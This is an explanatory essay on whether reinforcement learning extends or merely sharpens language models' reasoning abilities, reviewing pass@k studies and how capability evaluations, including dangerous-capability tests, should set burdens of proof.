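*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when allowed one attempt, but the base models overtook them when allowed many. On one set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's working on 25 easy word problems that it rarely solved, and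 found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing ability more dependable without extending it. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, however, did let a model solve more problems.

The pattern extends to agents that use tools. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 base models with their trained versions on three benchmarks. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the base version of Gemma 4 31B solved over 85% of tasks within 128 attempts, and the trained version 56%. These are the shares of tasks that each version solved always, sometimes and never:

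| Gemma 4 31B on WebShop | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in all 128 attempts | 0% | 26.0% |
| Solved in some attempts | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The base models needed help to show this. Oh and colleagues gave them a simple prompt and accepted looser formatting in their tool calls. On one benchmark, these changes raised the average share of tasks solved within 32 attempts from 15% to 49%. For the main comparison, the researchers also turned off thinking in the trained models, so the results may not reflect how those models perform in normal use.

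Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a mathematical explanation. Imagine a model with two strategies, one of which solves 60% of problems and the other the remaining 40%. If it uses each half the time, it has a 50% chance on every problem, and ten attempts solve practically all of them. If training makes it use the more successful strategy 90% of the time, the results become:

one attempt: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

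ten attempts: 0.6 × (1 − 0.1¹⁰) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 86%

Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any such gain on the first attempt makes at least one problem less likely to be solved. But the proof assumes that training only changes how often the model uses a fixed set of strategies, so it can't settle the dispute over whether training can create new ones.

A fall in the number of problems solved can also hide some gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that some problems a base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number became unsolvable. They attribute the overall loss to too much training on problems the model can already solve. On two hard benchmarks, continuing from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training problems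 raised first-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised the share solved within 256 attempts above the base model's. However, a problem that the base model solves once in 500 tries on average has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the problems counted as gains.

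The clearest evidence for new strategies comes from a small artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a model to shorten strings of letters one rule at a time. For instance, it could shorten "bae" to "a" by replacing "ae" with "c" and then "bc" with "a". After reinforcement learning, it combined such steps and went straight from "bae" to "a". With 16 attempts, it reliably solved problems at the two hardest levels, where the original model had solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. Those problems were hard because a step-by-step solution was too long for the space allowed, so the training may have taught faster methods more than it made unsolvable problems solvable. A language model trained to simplify logic circuits showed a similar improvement.

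Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, also report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) found this gain only when the model had first seen some examples that combined skills. After the model had seen two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that the effect depends on what the base model can do before reinforcement learning, so the dispute may have no single answer.

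When long reinforcement learning fixes a failure, the fix alone doesn't show whether the model already had the ability. If the earlier model solved the task even occasionally, with sound working, the training probably made it more reliable. If the earlier model failed in thousands of attempts, the training may have built the ability from simpler parts.

### Making the claim refutable

Gwern's principle that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence still holds after all this evidence. *The Elicitation Game* points out that people have sometimes brought out abilities long after a model's release. But the principle alone would let a model's defenders blame every failure on an untried prompt.

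The remedy is for both sides to agree before testing on how many prompts to try, who writes them, how many runs each gets, the effort setting, and which tools and information the model may have. For the biscuit problem, they might allow facts and general methods but no hint that the baking times add up. As with any repair, the final test uses new problems.

Suppose that 20 competent people each write one prompt, each prompt gets 50 runs on a problem, and all 1,000 runs fail. With 95% confidence, the average success rate for these prompts is below 0.3%. If the writers are typical of competent prompters, fewer than about 14% of the prompts such people would write work reliably, since otherwise 20 tries would probably have found one. This refutes the claim that a competent user could easily have got the right answer, but it doesn't show that no prompt would work. If someone later finds a prompt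 that works, the model's known capability goes up, and the report of what failed within the agreed limits remains true.

Nostalgebraist also doubted whether scores justify talking about capabilities at all. A student who gets half the questions on a maths test right may have learned half the material, or may have learned all of it and got tired. A language model may instead fail at random, respond differently depending on whether the question is worded "solve for X" or "find X", or keep making mistakes because it has begun to imitate a student who makes them. After reading tens of thousands of samples, nostalgebraist stopped thinking of models as knowing facts or mastering skills, and thought of them only as more or less likely to fail in particular ways.

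The same draft predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning. The Jacobian counterexample alone shows that this forecast was badly wrong, at least for models that developers also train to reason. The point about scores holds up better, since models with the same average can behave very differently. But a model that solves every new problem of some kind on nearly every run has a stable skill in any ordinary sense, so nostalgebraist's doubts apply mainly where success is inconsistent.

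### Who has to prove what

How much a failure proves also depends on what someone wants to decide. To judge whether a model could help an attacker break into a computer network, evaluators need to know the best result anyone could get from it. A 5% success rate would be alarming, because an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can keep trying, and 20 tries give a 64% chance of at least one success. A single failure, or even 20, is therefore only weak evidence that the model couldn't help.

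*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that tests for dangerous abilities must measure the most a model can do, using methods such as carefully written prompts and outside tools. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2024) advises testers to use the best-performing version of a model and then sort the remaining failures into "spurious" ones, which have an easy fix and don't reflect a real limit on capability, and "real" ones, which have no obvious fix.

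These evaluators would like an upper bound on what a model can do, but tests by their nature give a lower one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that safeguards must cover more than the abilities a test has demonstrated, though nobody can be certain how much more. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats elicitation as a way to set an upper bound, and distinguishes two dangers it has to cover. People might modify the model or build software around it to get more out of it, or something in ordinary use might trigger dangerous behaviour that the tests never did. Such a bound depends on the assumption that the testers tried at least as hard as an attacker would.

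The results on reinforcement learning complicate METR's advice. The version that performs best on one attempt may solve fewer tasks in 128 attempts than its base model. If attackers could get the base model, evaluators should also test it over many attempts.

A company deciding whether to let a model handle refunds needs to know how often the model succeeds with ordinary requests at the setting the company will use, and how bad the worst cases are. One impressive success proves little here, just as one failure proves little in a test for danger. It takes 59 successes in a row just to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 successes in a row. The test requests also have to resemble the ones customers will make, including the badly worded ones.

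In its current guidance, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, treats the reliability of agents as a separate subject. It applies much of its testing advice to agents as well, but refers readers to other work on their reliability, including that of Rabanser and colleagues.

The same burdens apply in arguments about what models can do. To claim that a model cannot plan three trays of biscuits, a critic has to show that a serious, agreed search for a working prompt failed. Anyone who says people can rely on the model has to report the 55% at the default setting as well as the 95% at the high one.
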